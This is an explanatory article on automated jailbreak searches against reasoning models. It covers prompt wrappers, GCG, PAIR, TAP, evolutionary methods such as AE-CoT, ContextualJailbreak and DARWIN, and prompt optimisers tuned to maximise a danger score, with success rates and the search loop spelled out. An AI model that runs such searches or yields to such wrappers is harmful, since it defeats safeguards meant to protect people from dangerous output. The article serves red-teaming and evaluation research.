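# Automated search for prompt wrappers that jailbreak reasoning models

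## Reasoning models, refusals and prompt wrappers

A large language model is a program that replies to a prompt by producing text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce content its safety training should make it refuse. Many jailbreaks leave the harmful request intact and add text around it, such as an invented setting or instructions. Added text that can be used with many different requests is called a prompt wrapper. People wrote the first wrappers by hand, but since 2023 researchers have also built programs that search for them. Such a program generates a wrapper, tries it on the model under test (the target model), scores the reply, and uses the score to choose what to try next.

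Automated searches for jailbreak wrappers now also target reasoning models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. A refusal can begin in that reasoning, so a search can target the reasoning as well as the answer.

### A trace, then an answer

OpenAI trained its o1 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), these models can produce a long chain of thought, called the reasoning trace, before responding. A developer may show the trace to users, summarise it or hide it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, put the trace and the answer in separate channels and have a three-level setting that controls the trace's average length.

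Both parts come out of the same token-by-token process. If x is the prompt and y the whole output, then

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, cut this product in two at the point where the trace ends:

p(trace, answer | prompt) = p(trace | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, trace)

The model can write many different traces for the same prompt, so the overall chance of a refusal is the average of the chance after each trace, weighted by how likely that trace is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 in 100 traces for a given request conclude that policy forbids it. The model refuses 99% of the time after such a trace and 20% of the time after any other. It then refuses 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 of the time, or about 95%. If a changed prompt leads only 40 in 100 traces to that conclusion, and the refusal rates after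 each kind of trace stay the same, refusals fall to about 52%. A prompt could also lower the overall rate by making the model less likely to refuse after reaching that conclusion.

### Refusing inside the trace

In older safety training, people or models label replies as good or bad, and the target model has to infer the rules from those labels. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes the failures of this approach to the model having to respond immediately and never seeing the rules themselves. The method it proposes, also called deliberative alignment, teaches a reasoning model the text of OpenAI's safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before it answers.

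OpenAI begins with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. It places the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message) and has the model respond to safety-related requests, so that its reasoning traces refer to the policy. A second model with access to the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the filtered examples. The deletion matters because the model must now produce the policy reasoning from memory. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model's scores for the responses serve as the reward.

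One trace that OpenAI published shows the result. A user had asked for payment methods that the police could not track, encoding the request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and surrounding it with instructions meant to encourage compliance. In the trace, the model decodes the message, restates it in plain words, refers to the policy, notes that the user is attempting a trick, and concludes that it must refuse. It states this decision in ordinary English before beginning its answer, which is a one-line refusal.

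OpenAI reported that o1 refused more jailbreak prompts and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. It used the same training for the two gpt-oss models, which avoided unsafe output in 96% to 99% of cases in OpenAI's tests with known jailbreaks, depending on the model and the kind of harm. Those are good scores, but a fixed list of known attacks is an easier test than a program that can search for new ones.

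Outside researchers have had to rebuild parts of the method because OpenAI's account did not include a policy set or training data they could use. *STAR-1* (2025) supplies written policies for eight categories of harm, each with an objective and rules for responding. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model.

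### Why the surrounding text matters

The factorisation does not separate the request from the rest of the prompt. Its first factor is p(trace | prompt), where the prompt is everything the model receives. To refuse, the model has to identify the request in its trace, state what it amounts to, match it to a rule and reach a verdict. Each step is generated text, and its probability depends on all the text before it, including any text an attacker has put around the request. In the cipher example, the model had to recover the request before it could judge it.

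Models without a reasoning trace are vulnerable to wrappers in the same way, since their refusals also depend on the whole prompt. A trace adds more places where the surrounding text can have an effect, but also more chances for the model to detect a trick. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

OpenAI tested whether text in one part of a prompt could override an instruction in another. A system message forbade its models to say the harmless phrase "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and user messages then tried to get the phrase anyway. OpenAI had trained the models to rank system messages above user messages, but the larger gpt-oss model passed only 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%. o4-mini, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI had kept private, passed 92% of the time. All three had scored about the same on known jailbreaks. OpenAI wrote that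 explaining the gap would take more research.

### What a wrapper is

Formally, a wrapper is a function w that takes a request q and returns a prompt w(q). In the simplest case it puts fixed text a before the request and fixed text b after it:

w(q) = a + q + b

If a is empty, the wrapper is a suffix. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the fixed text with its open slot a "template", the text that fills the slot a "question", and the combination a "jailbreak prompt". In the "access granted" test, q would be the instruction to output the phrase and w the text around it. The same w could then wrap an instruction to output another forbidden phrase.

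Whether the text has to work once or many times makes for two different search problems. Let J(q, y) be 1 if a judge (a model or classifier that scores responses) finds that reply y fulfils request q, and 0 otherwise. A search tuned to one request looks for a single prompt x that makes J(q, y) = 1 likely when the target model replies to x. A search for a reusable wrapper has a list of requests q₁ to qₙ and looks for the w that maximises the average

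(1/n) × Σᵢ P[ J(qᵢ, y) = 1 when the target replies to w(qᵢ) ]

A wrapper could average well on that list but suit only those n requests, so it should be tested on requests not used in the search. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tuned one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tried it on 100 others. It worked on 98 of them with Vicuna-7B and 84 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, both small open models of that year. A universal jailbreak, in the sense now relevant to safety, is one wrapper or procedure that works across most requests in a harmful domain.

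Request-specific prompts also require a new search for every request, whereas a reusable wrapper only has to be found once. After that, anyone with a copy can paste in their own request.

Researchers take the requests for these experiments mostly from shared sets:

- AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built, has 500 harmful strings and roughly as many harmful instructions.
- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 behaviours, of which it reserves 410 for testing so that nobody tunes an attack on them.
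- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, combines 313 forbidden prompts with a scorer that gives credit for useful content and not for the mere absence of a refusal.

### White-box and black-box access

The search methods available depend on what the searcher can observe. With white-box access, the searcher has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would alter the output probabilities. With black-box access, the searcher can only send prompts and read replies, as any customer of a commercial model can. *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of attacks and defences by Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025), makes roughly this distinction.

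Some methods fall between white-box and black-box access because they need no gradients but do need the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which some commercial services partly disclose. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) count this as black-box access in *TASO*. When comparing methods, it is safer to reserve the term for searches that use only inputs and outputs, because token probabilities provide a graded signal even when a prompt fails, while the text of a refusal may provide very little information.

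### The methods of 2023

The methods below first succeeded against models that are now long out of date, but later searches reuse parts of these methods, and researchers still run them as baselines.

The first templates were written by hand, and users shared them online. Yu and colleagues collected 77 that would accept any question and tried each with 100 harmful questions. The best single template worked on 99 questions with ChatGPT and 20 with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where 47 of the 77 templates failed on every question. Updates also broke templates. One that worked on an older version of ChatGPT failed on its successor until the researchers added text in front of it. Training against known templates had evidently left the model vulnerable to slight variations of them.

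GPTFuzzer, built by Yu and colleagues, borrows from fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program altered inputs. It picks a template from a pool, has a language model alter it (by rephrasing, shortening, extending or crossing it with another), inserts a question and queries the target. If a judge marks the reply as a success, GPTFuzzer adds the new template to the pool. Otherwise it discards the template. The search produces a reusable wrapper and needs only black-box access to the target.

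Zou and colleagues had taken a white-box route a few months earlier. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, adds a string of tokens after the request and improves it one token at a time. Gradients suggest which replacements look promising, the program tests a batch of them exactly, and it keeps the best. The quantity it minimises is

loss = −log p(agreeable opening | prompt)

on the theory that a reply which begins by agreeing will tend to carry on. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish, so a simple filter for improbable text can catch them. AutoDAN, by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, keeps the same loss but starts from a hand-written prompt and evolves readable variants with a genetic algorithm. It uses no gradients for this, though it does need the model's token probabilities.

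Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, dropped that requirement too. In their method, PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt for one particular request, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model uses the prompt, reply and score to write a new version. Successful attacks on Vicuna-13B took ten queries on average, while GCG used about 256,000 per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama-2 and 0% with Claude 2. Ten popular hand-written templates averaged 56% with Vicuna, 3% with GPT-4 and 0% with Llama-2. This comparison somewhat favors PAIR, since it could make up to 90 attempts at each request and each template had one.

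At the end of 2023, *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. At each step, an attacker model writes several variations of a prompt (branching). TAP discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target (pruning) and carries only the best-scoring prompts forward. It succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4, compared with 60% for the best earlier method, and used fewer queries. Removing only branching cut success against GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%. Removing only pruning kept success within 12 points of the full method but nearly doubled the number of queries.

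| Method | What the search changes | What it must observe | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | Template around the request | Replies only | Reusable |
| GCG | Suffix of tokens | Weights and gradients | One request or reusable |
| AutoDAN | Readable text around the request | Token probabilities | One request, then tried on others |
| PAIR | The whole prompt | Replies only | One request |
| TAP | The whole prompt | Replies only | One request |

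Lin and colleagues point out that all such methods are searches with three interchangeable parts: the set of texts the program may try, the goal it scores them against, and the operation for moving from one text to the next. Later work has often recombined these parts. Wang and colleagues alternate between improving a template and improving a suffix. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) builds on TAP and describes it as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at every round.

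It is harder to say how well the original methods still work. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 50 AdvBench requests against three open models, the newest of which was Qwen3-8B. On that model, PAIR succeeded on 90% of requests when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but on only 20% when a second model had to find the reply specific and convincing. AutoDAN fell from 86% to 46% and GCG from 74% to 28%. The methods had unequal budgets, so their ranking means little. They still work on some requests against a small open model, but their measured success rates depend heavily on the judge.

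### Who runs these searches

Developers run automated searches for jailbreak wrappers to find weaknesses before release, a practice known as red teaming. Mazeika and colleagues observe that companies had relied on manual red teaming, which cannot cover the range of situations a widely used model will encounter. Yu and colleagues add that hand-written attacks take expertise and time, that the people who write them have blind spots, and that each new model version requires new attacks. Developers can repeat an automated search on every version and use the successful attacks in the next round of safety training.

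Researchers outside the companies also want to check developers' claims. They can do this with black-box methods, which need no cooperation from the developer. Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

The same programs would also help people who want the harmful answers. Mehrotra and colleagues think automated attacks reveal more serious flaws than manual ones because anyone can use them without understanding how language models work. The developer of a commercial model can respond to a published wrapper by retraining the model or adding a filter. But OpenAI acknowledges that once it releases a model's weights, it can't add safeguards to the copies people already have or revoke access to them.

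## How an evolutionary search over wrappers works

An evolutionary search keeps a small set of wrappers (the population) and repeatedly replaces the low-scoring ones with altered copies of the high-scoring ones. GPTFuzzer and AutoDAN did this in 2023. Searches aimed at newer models use the same procedure but vary other things, such as the parts of a fake reasoning trace or the turns of an invented conversation.

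### What the search maximises

A judge that reports only success or failure gives the program little to go on, because most early attempts fail and all failures get the same mark. Most evolutionary searches therefore use a graded score. Let S(q, y) be the judge's score for reply y to request q, for example from 0 for a refusal to 5 for a complete answer. For a single request q, the search looks for

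w* = argmax over w in W of E[ S(q, y) ], where y is the target's reply to w(q)

Here W is the set of wrappers the program can build, argmax selects the w with the largest value, and E is the average over the replies the target might write. Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as an Attack Surface*, optimise this value for one request at a time with AE-CoT, their search against reasoning models. Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, also average the score over a list of requests, which favours wrappers that work on more than one.

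The program can only estimate E from the replies it has collected, often just one per wrapper. Suppose ten wrappers each have a 30% chance of getting a top score. If the program tries each once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, but the winner still has only a 30% chance of working the next time. AE-CoT partly guards against such lucky results by sending any top-scoring prompt to the target again and accepting it only if the new reply also passes.

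A search can also exploit the judge's mistakes. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) studied evolutionary searches for computer programs, including programs that schedule database transactions, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. The best scheduler scored five times the baseline because it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions and the scoring code accepted the incomplete schedule. If a judge of harmfulness has a similar flaw, a jailbreak search can produce prompts that score well but elicit nothing harmful.

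### The loop

The search repeats a short cycle:

1. Propose a starting population, either at random or from known attacks.
2. Put the request into each wrapper and send the result to the target model.
3. Have the judge score each reply.
4. Keep the best wrappers and select parents for new ones, favouring high scores.
5. Combine or alter the parents to make new wrappers, then return to step 2.

Each pass is a generation. The program stops when a reply passes the success threshold, scores stop improving or the query budget runs out. Without early stopping, the number of calls to the target is roughly population × generations × requests, with about as many calls to the judge.

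These totals vary a lot. AE-CoT uses ten candidates and three generations, which comes to about 30 calls per request plus a few rechecks. A genetic search in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tried a median of 720 candidates per harmful behaviour, while a search in which a model rewrote its own prompts tried 24.

The same loop can search for prompts that serve purposes other than jailbreaking. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) uses it to improve prompts for ordinary tasks on reasoning models, with eight candidates, two generations and a judge that checks for the exact right answer. Even that judge needed three revisions after people reviewed 12 of the failures.

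### Three kinds of search space

The simplest option is to let the entire template vary. *X-Teaming Evolutionary M2S* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2025) starts from attacks that take several turns of conversation and searches for templates that pack all the user's turns into one prompt. A language model writes each new template, and the program rejects any that lack the required slots. A template can be almost any text, but joining halves of two templates would usually produce nonsense, so the search depends on the model to make sensible changes.

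AE-CoT instead describes a wrapper by nine attributes, such as its setting and its style of reasoning, with at most 50 options for each. This allows at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ combinations, although some options only go with certain others. A rendering step turns the nine choices into text that resembles part of a reasoning trace. The program can swap attributes between wrappers without using a model to write text, and the results still read coherently. However, it can't try ideas that aren't on its lists.

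*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that searches over simulated conversations. An attacker model writes a script with turns for both the user and the assistant, ending in the request. The program sends the whole script to the target in one call, so the target receives earlier assistant turns that it did not write.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues tested whether the division into turns mattered by sending the same material to four open models in three formats. The table gives the average share of requests that reached each score from 0 to 5.

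| Format | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full script, in separate turns | 97.5% | 90% |
| Full script, joined into one message | 73.5% | 29% |
| Final message only | 37.5% | 9% |

The separate turns clearly helped these scripts. But the search had selected the scripts because they worked as conversations, so the comparison favours that format. A search over single messages might have found better ones.

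On gpt-oss-120b, the final message alone (last row) scored 4 or 5 for a surprisingly high 48% of requests, whereas the benchmark's original requests never did. This is probably because the attacker model had already reworded the request in the final message. If so, much of the effect came from the rewording rather than the surrounding conversation.

### Starting from known attacks

If the model flatly refuses every wrapper in the starting population, they all score 0 and the program has no basis for choosing among them. Researchers therefore usually start with material from attacks that have worked before. GPTFuzzer started with hand-written templates, and Kim and colleagues started with three existing formats.

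AE-CoT takes its attribute options from H-CoT, an earlier attack on reasoning models that uses fixed templates. Li and colleagues ran H-CoT against OpenAI's o1 on the 50 tasks in the Malicious-Educator benchmark and cut the resulting texts into attributes. Every AE-CoT candidate, including the first ten, is therefore made from pieces of a known attack.

This saves queries but makes the results harder to interpret, since some of the success comes from the seeds. Li and colleagues also tested AE-CoT on Malicious-Educator, where it succeeded on 94% to 100% of requests across four models. The option lists came from those same tasks, and H-CoT had already reached 90% to 100% on them without evolutionary search.

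It helps when researchers report how well the seeds do on their own. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published attacks into runnable programs and had an AI agent revise each one. Average success rose from 18.8% to 47.3%, and one attack went from 0.5% to 60.5%, so an attack that has stopped working can still be a useful seed. The agent had tuned its revisions on the same requests, which probably inflates these gains. But on 50 new requests, a selection of the best evolved attacks averaged 76.3% across seven models, compared with 38.5% for the best original ones, so the seeds account for only part of the final success here.

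Seeds also limit what a search is likely to find. A program that recombines known attacks mostly tries variants of them, so its failure on a new model is weak evidence that other kinds of wrapper would fail too.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

Selection decides which wrappers become parents. In tournament selection, which AE-CoT uses, the program draws a few wrappers at random and takes the best of that group. A mediocre wrapper can therefore become a parent if it happens to meet weak competition. ContextualJailbreak groups its earlier scripts by score and picks group i with probability

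pᵢ = (1 − ε) × exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ) + ε/K

Here sᵢ is the group's score, K is the number of groups, τ sets how strongly the program prefers high scores, and ε is the small share of probability that it divides equally among all groups. In an invented example with ε = 0.2, τ = 1 and three groups scoring 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are about 14%, 26% and 60%. Without the equal share, the lowest group would get 9%. Sometimes selecting weak scripts makes the search less likely to settle too early on variations of one idea.

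Elitism means copying the best wrapper into the next generation unchanged, so the best recorded score can't fall even if every new wrapper is worse.

Crossover builds a new wrapper from parts of two parents, so it can only rearrange what the population already contains. Mutation changes part of a wrapper at random, which can introduce an option that the starting population lacked or that selection has removed.

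*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025) compared crossover and mutation in a search over persona descriptions, with GPT-4o-mini as the target. Each generation produced ten new prompts, and the researchers ran each setting five times. Refusals fell fastest with five crossovers and five mutations, more slowly with ten mutations, and slowest with ten crossovers. *NAAMSE* (2026), which tests AI agents, also found that mutation alone got stuck in local optima, meaning prompts that no small change improves. A version that also drew prompts from a stored collection reached the maximum score several times.

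The mutation rate is the chance that each part of a new wrapper changes. If it is too low, the population soon consists of near-copies. If it is too high, the program destroys good combinations as fast as it finds them. AE-CoT adjusts the rate μ after each generation k, according to whether the best score has improved:

μₖ₊₁ = max(μₖ − δ, μ_min) if the best score rose
μₖ₊₁ = min(μₖ + δ, μ_max) if it did not

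The search thus makes smaller changes while it is succeeding and larger ones when it stalls. AE-CoT starts at the minimum rate and runs for only three generations, so this rule has very few chances to change the rate.

### A toy search

Suppose a model normally answers in prose, and the aim is to make it rhyme. A wrapper has three attributes: the audience (adults, children or unstated), the form (paragraph, verse or list) and the length (short, medium or long). That makes 27 possible wrappers. The judge counts rhyming pairs of lines, up to five. The population is four wrappers, and the scores below are invented.

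| Generation | Wrapper | Audience | Form | Length | Origin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | adults | paragraph | short | random | 0 |
| Start | B | children | paragraph | long | random | 2 |
| Start | C | adults | verse | long | random | 3 |
| Start | D | children | list | medium | random | 1 |
| 1 | C | adults | verse | long | kept as best | 3 |
| 1 | E | children | verse | long | crossover of B and C | 4 |
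| 1 | F | adults | paragraph | long | crossover of B and C | 1 |
| 1 | G | adults | verse | short | mutation of C | 2 |
| 2 | E | children | verse | long | kept as best | 4 |
| 2 | H | children | verse | short | crossover of E and G | 5 |
| 2 | I | children | list | long | mutation of E | 1 |
| 2 | J | unstated | verse | long | mutation of C | 3 |

The average score rises from 1.5 to 2.5 and then to 3.25, while the best score rises from 3 to 5. C and E keep their scores when they carry over, so the search uses ten target calls.

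Wrapper H inherited its short verse from G, which had looked like a step backwards. Shortening the verse lowered the score for adults from 3 to 2 but raised the score for children from 4 to 5. G became a parent only because it happened to be drawn against F in a tournament. If the program had always bred from the top two wrappers, it would have crossed E with C, which differ only in audience, and produced nothing new.

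An adaptive mutation rate would have stayed low here because the best score rose in both generations. If the best score had stayed at 3, the program would have started changing more attributes at a time.

H might also rhyme well on this one question and badly on others. To find a reusable wrapper, the program could score each candidate on 20 questions, which would take 200 calls instead of ten.

Random sampling can also find a wrapper that scores 5. If H is the only one of the 27 that does, ten different wrappers drawn at random would include it 37% of the time. If three do, the chance of drawing at least one of them rises to 77%. Selection and crossover are most useful when good wrappers are rare and resemble wrappers that are nearly good.

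### AE-CoT on six reasoning models

Li and colleagues presented AE-CoT at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Before the search begins, a separate model rewords the harmful request in milder terms. AE-CoT then adds a fixed instruction about the structure of the answer, followed by an imitation reasoning trace that the search evolves. It puts the best results into another template to strengthen them. GPT-4o scores the replies from 0 to 5, and a request counts as a success if at least one reply scores 3 or more.

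The main test used 50 requests from AdvBench. The table compares AE-CoT with H-CoT, the fixed-template attack that supplied its parts.

| Target model | AE-CoT | H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 92% | 54% |
| o3-mini | 88% | 86% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking mode | 96% | 90% |

GPT-5 was the hardest target. In a further test on newer models, AE-CoT succeeded on 50% of requests to GPT-5 and 80% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro. All of these models now have successors.

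On four of the six targets, AE-CoT beat H-CoT by only two to six percentage points, or one to three requests out of 50. The large gains were on o1-mini and GPT-5. AE-CoT also did better than CL-GSO, another evolutionary search, which reached 62% on o1-mini and 30% on GPT-5. CL-GSO took more than three times as long per request on o1-mini.

Li and colleagues measured target calls and cost on five requests, all of which succeeded. Each request took about 19 target calls and cost $0.35 on average. A failed request uses up the whole budget, so the averages would be higher on a target like GPT-5, where about half of requests fail.

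The individual runs took 22, 16, 32, 10 and 14 calls. The ten-call run ended within the starting population, before any crossover or mutation. Thirty or so candidates are a tiny sample of a space that could hold 2 × 10¹⁵. A search that small can succeed so often only if working combinations are common in the space, which is to be expected when the options come from an attack that already works.

### What the search contributes to AE-CoT

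An ablation removes one part of a system at a time to see how much that part matters. Li and colleagues did this on o1-mini, with these results:

| Version | Success rate | Average score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full AE-CoT | 90% | 3.8 |
| One generation only | 80% | 3.6 |
| No adaptive mutation rate | 60% | 3.0 |
| No initial rewording | 50% | 3.4 |

Stopping after one generation lowered AE-CoT's success on o1-mini by ten points, while leaving out the initial rewording lowered it by 40. The rewording happens once, before the search. On this evidence, most of AE-CoT's success on o1-mini comes from the rewording and the ready-made options, and the later generations add a modest amount.

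Even the ten-point difference between 90% and 80% could easily have arisen by chance. With 50 requests, it amounts to five requests, or about 1.4 standard errors. AE-CoT's success rate on o3-mini varies by as much within the paper, from 88% in the main table to 100% in a later comparison on the same requests.

Li and colleagues single out the adaptive mutation rate as particularly important, but their figures are hard to reconcile. The version that ran for one generation scored 80%, and an adaptive rate has no effect in a search that short. A search that starts the same way, keeps its best wrapper and continues for two more generations at a constant rate should do at least as well, yet the version without the adaptive rate scored 60%. Either chance played a large part or the two versions differed in some other way.

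The effect was smaller in a separate test on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adaptive rate succeeded 100% of the time, a constant rate and a gradually declining rate each succeeded 90% of the time, and a rate chosen at random each generation succeeded 88% of the time. The adaptive version was also the fastest, at 206 seconds per success compared with 296 for the constant rate.

In another ablation, Li and colleagues removed the nine attributes one at a time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success fell from 100% to between 80% and 98%, so no single attribute was essential. This also suggests that many combinations of attributes work.

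### Searches for one template or system prompt

AE-CoT starts a new search for each request. Kim and colleagues instead looked for templates that worked with many different attacks. They used GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, as both the target and the judge. In each generation, a model received the results so far and proposed new templates based on the successful ones. They had to set a strict success threshold because so many of the original templates passed a lenient one that there was nothing left to improve.

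The search ran for five generations and produced two new templates. The three original templates succeeded in 69 of 150 trials (46%) and the two new ones in 34 of 80 (42.5%), for a total of 103 of 230 (44.8%). Success rates by generation were about 50%, 45%, 43%, 47% and 38%. With only 40 or 50 trials per template, one of the new templates could still be slightly better than the old ones, but the results show no sign of improvement on GPT-4.1. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that searching over structure reliably strengthens such prompts.

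Shamsi and colleagues got a clearer result with DSPy, which was not designed for jailbreaking. It is a software framework for building applications out of calls to language models, and it includes optimisers that rewrite a prompt to improve whatever measure the developer chooses. The researchers chose a danger score from 0 to 1, which GPT-5.1 assigned to each reply. They had three of the optimisers rewrite the system prompt, starting from a short generic instruction to answer and using 150 harmful prompts as training material.

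| Average danger score | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

Every optimiser raised the score on every model. Each started from the same plain instruction rather than a known jailbreak, so the starting prompt explains little of the gain, except on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already scored 0.645 with that prompt.

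MIPROv2 beat GEPA on Llama 4 and Qwen3, although Shamsi and colleagues describe a consistent ranking of SIMBA first, GEPA second and MIPROv2 third. The optimisers also ran with different settings and budgets, so the table is a poor guide to which method is better. It does show that someone who can write a system prompt and define a score can run this kind of search with ordinary development tools. A rise in the average danger score from 0.046 to 0.347 could come from many slightly more dangerous replies or a few much more dangerous ones, so the score should not be read as a success rate.

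### How ContextualJailbreak searches

ContextualJailbreak works on one request at a time and allows up to 100 attempts. For each attempt, it draws up to two earlier scripts and picks one of five general ways to frame a conversation, which serve as mutation operators. An attacker model, Qwen3-8B, receives the scripts, their scores and the judge's reasons, and writes a new script. There is no separate crossover step, but the attacker model can blend the scripts it receives.

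A small model first screens the target's reply and gives clear refusals a score of 0. The main judge, gpt-oss-120b, scores only the remaining replies, which reduces calls to the larger model. The program stores the script with its score and stops once a script scores 5.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues began with nine framings and tested how many to keep, using gpt-oss-20b as the target. The search got a score of 5 on 86% of 50 requests with three framings, 90% with four, 88% with five and 80% with eight. Using more than four did not help, perhaps because weaker framings used up attempts, but most of these differences amount to only a few requests.

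The framings also seemed to help at different stages. Some most often moved a request from a refusal to a partial answer, while another was best at completing a nearly complete answer. This is a reason to keep operators that look mediocre judged only by final successes.

On the same 50 requests, ContextualJailbreak scored 4 or 5 on every request with gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, and on 90% with gpt-oss-120b. It reached 100% on Qwen3-8B within ten attempts. On gpt-oss-120b, its success rate was 40% after ten attempts, 74% after 50 and 90% after 100.

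That rise does not by itself show that the search learns from its failures, because success within a budget also rises when attempts are independent. If each attempt had a fixed 5% chance of success on every request, 40% of requests would succeed within ten attempts and 92% within 50. The actual curve is flatter, as it would be if some requests were much harder than others. Detecting learning would require comparing the search with 100 scripts written without feedback, but the paper's baselines are other attacks.

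### Comparing search with plain sampling

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared evolutionary search with two simpler methods on harmless problems in four domains, including mathematical bounds and machine learning competitions. One baseline drew programs independently from a language model and kept the best. The other showed the model some earlier programs that had run successfully, but used no other part of evolutionary search. In every domain, at least one baseline matched or beat a purpose-built evolutionary system with the same budget.

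Oved and colleagues found that counting requests rather than tokens favours evolution. A prompt that asks a model to improve an earlier candidate has to include that candidate and often several others, so it uses about six times as many tokens as a fresh request. After they gave both methods the same number of tokens and removed candidates that exploited the scoring code, evolution beat fresh requests by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem, where small changes to a good solution kept improving it. Evolution was still improving when the comparison ended, so these margins may be too low.

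Jailbreak studies that count only calls to the target could have the same accounting problem. ContextualJailbreak gives its attacker model earlier scripts and the judge's comments, and a count of attempts doesn't include that text.

Comparing search methods by single runs can also mislead. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), by Oved, Pony and colleagues, one method ranked last on a task when each method was run once, but first when each was run 40 times and only its best result was kept. Rankings of jailbreak searches could also change with the number of restarts.

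The best evidence that evolution helps against recent models comes from *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Its program keeps a pool of attack strategies, collects new ones from public sources and creates others through crossover and mutation. It tests each new strategy on a local model before adding it to the pool. During an attack, it uses the target's replies to decide which strategies to combine, and it sends at most 60 queries per request.

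| Success on HarmBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DARWIN | 99.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 78.2% |
| No crossover or mutation | 89.5% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 56.5% |
| No new strategies from outside | 86.0% | 76.8% | 74.5% | 52.0% |

Removing crossover and mutation lowered performance by 10 to 22 points. The drop was largest on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the hardest target, and smallest on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the easiest. This is consistent with the toy search, since random choices do worst where working wrappers are rare. Cutting off outside strategies lowered performance slightly more on all four models, so collecting other people's attacks was at least as valuable as breeding new ones.

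Qi and colleagues also compared DARWIN with random draws from a fixed pool of 200 collected strategies, as many as DARWIN had. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the random draws succeeded on 25.2% of requests, 53 points below the full system. Crossover and mutation can't explain most of that gap, because DARWIN still reached 56.5% without them. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from screening strategies in advance and using the target's replies to choose the next strategy.

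## Searches in which a model writes and revises the attacks

An evolutionary search can run on scores alone, without any information about why a wrapper failed. When a language model writes the candidates, it can also use the wording of the target's reply, as in PAIR (2023). Reasoning models may give such a search more information, because a refusal can come with a reasoning trace that explains it.

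### Text as feedback

Let wᵢ be the i-th wrapper, yᵢ the target's reply, rᵢ its reasoning trace and sᵢ the judge's score. A score-driven search chooses the next wrapper from the earlier wrappers and their scores. An attacker model instead draws it from

p(wₜ₊₁ | q, (w₁, r₁, y₁, s₁), …, (wₜ, rₜ, yₜ, sₜ))

where q is the request. If the developer hides the trace, every rᵢ drops out. If the target also gives the same stock refusal each time, the replies carry almost no information either, and the attacker model has little more to go on than a random search does.

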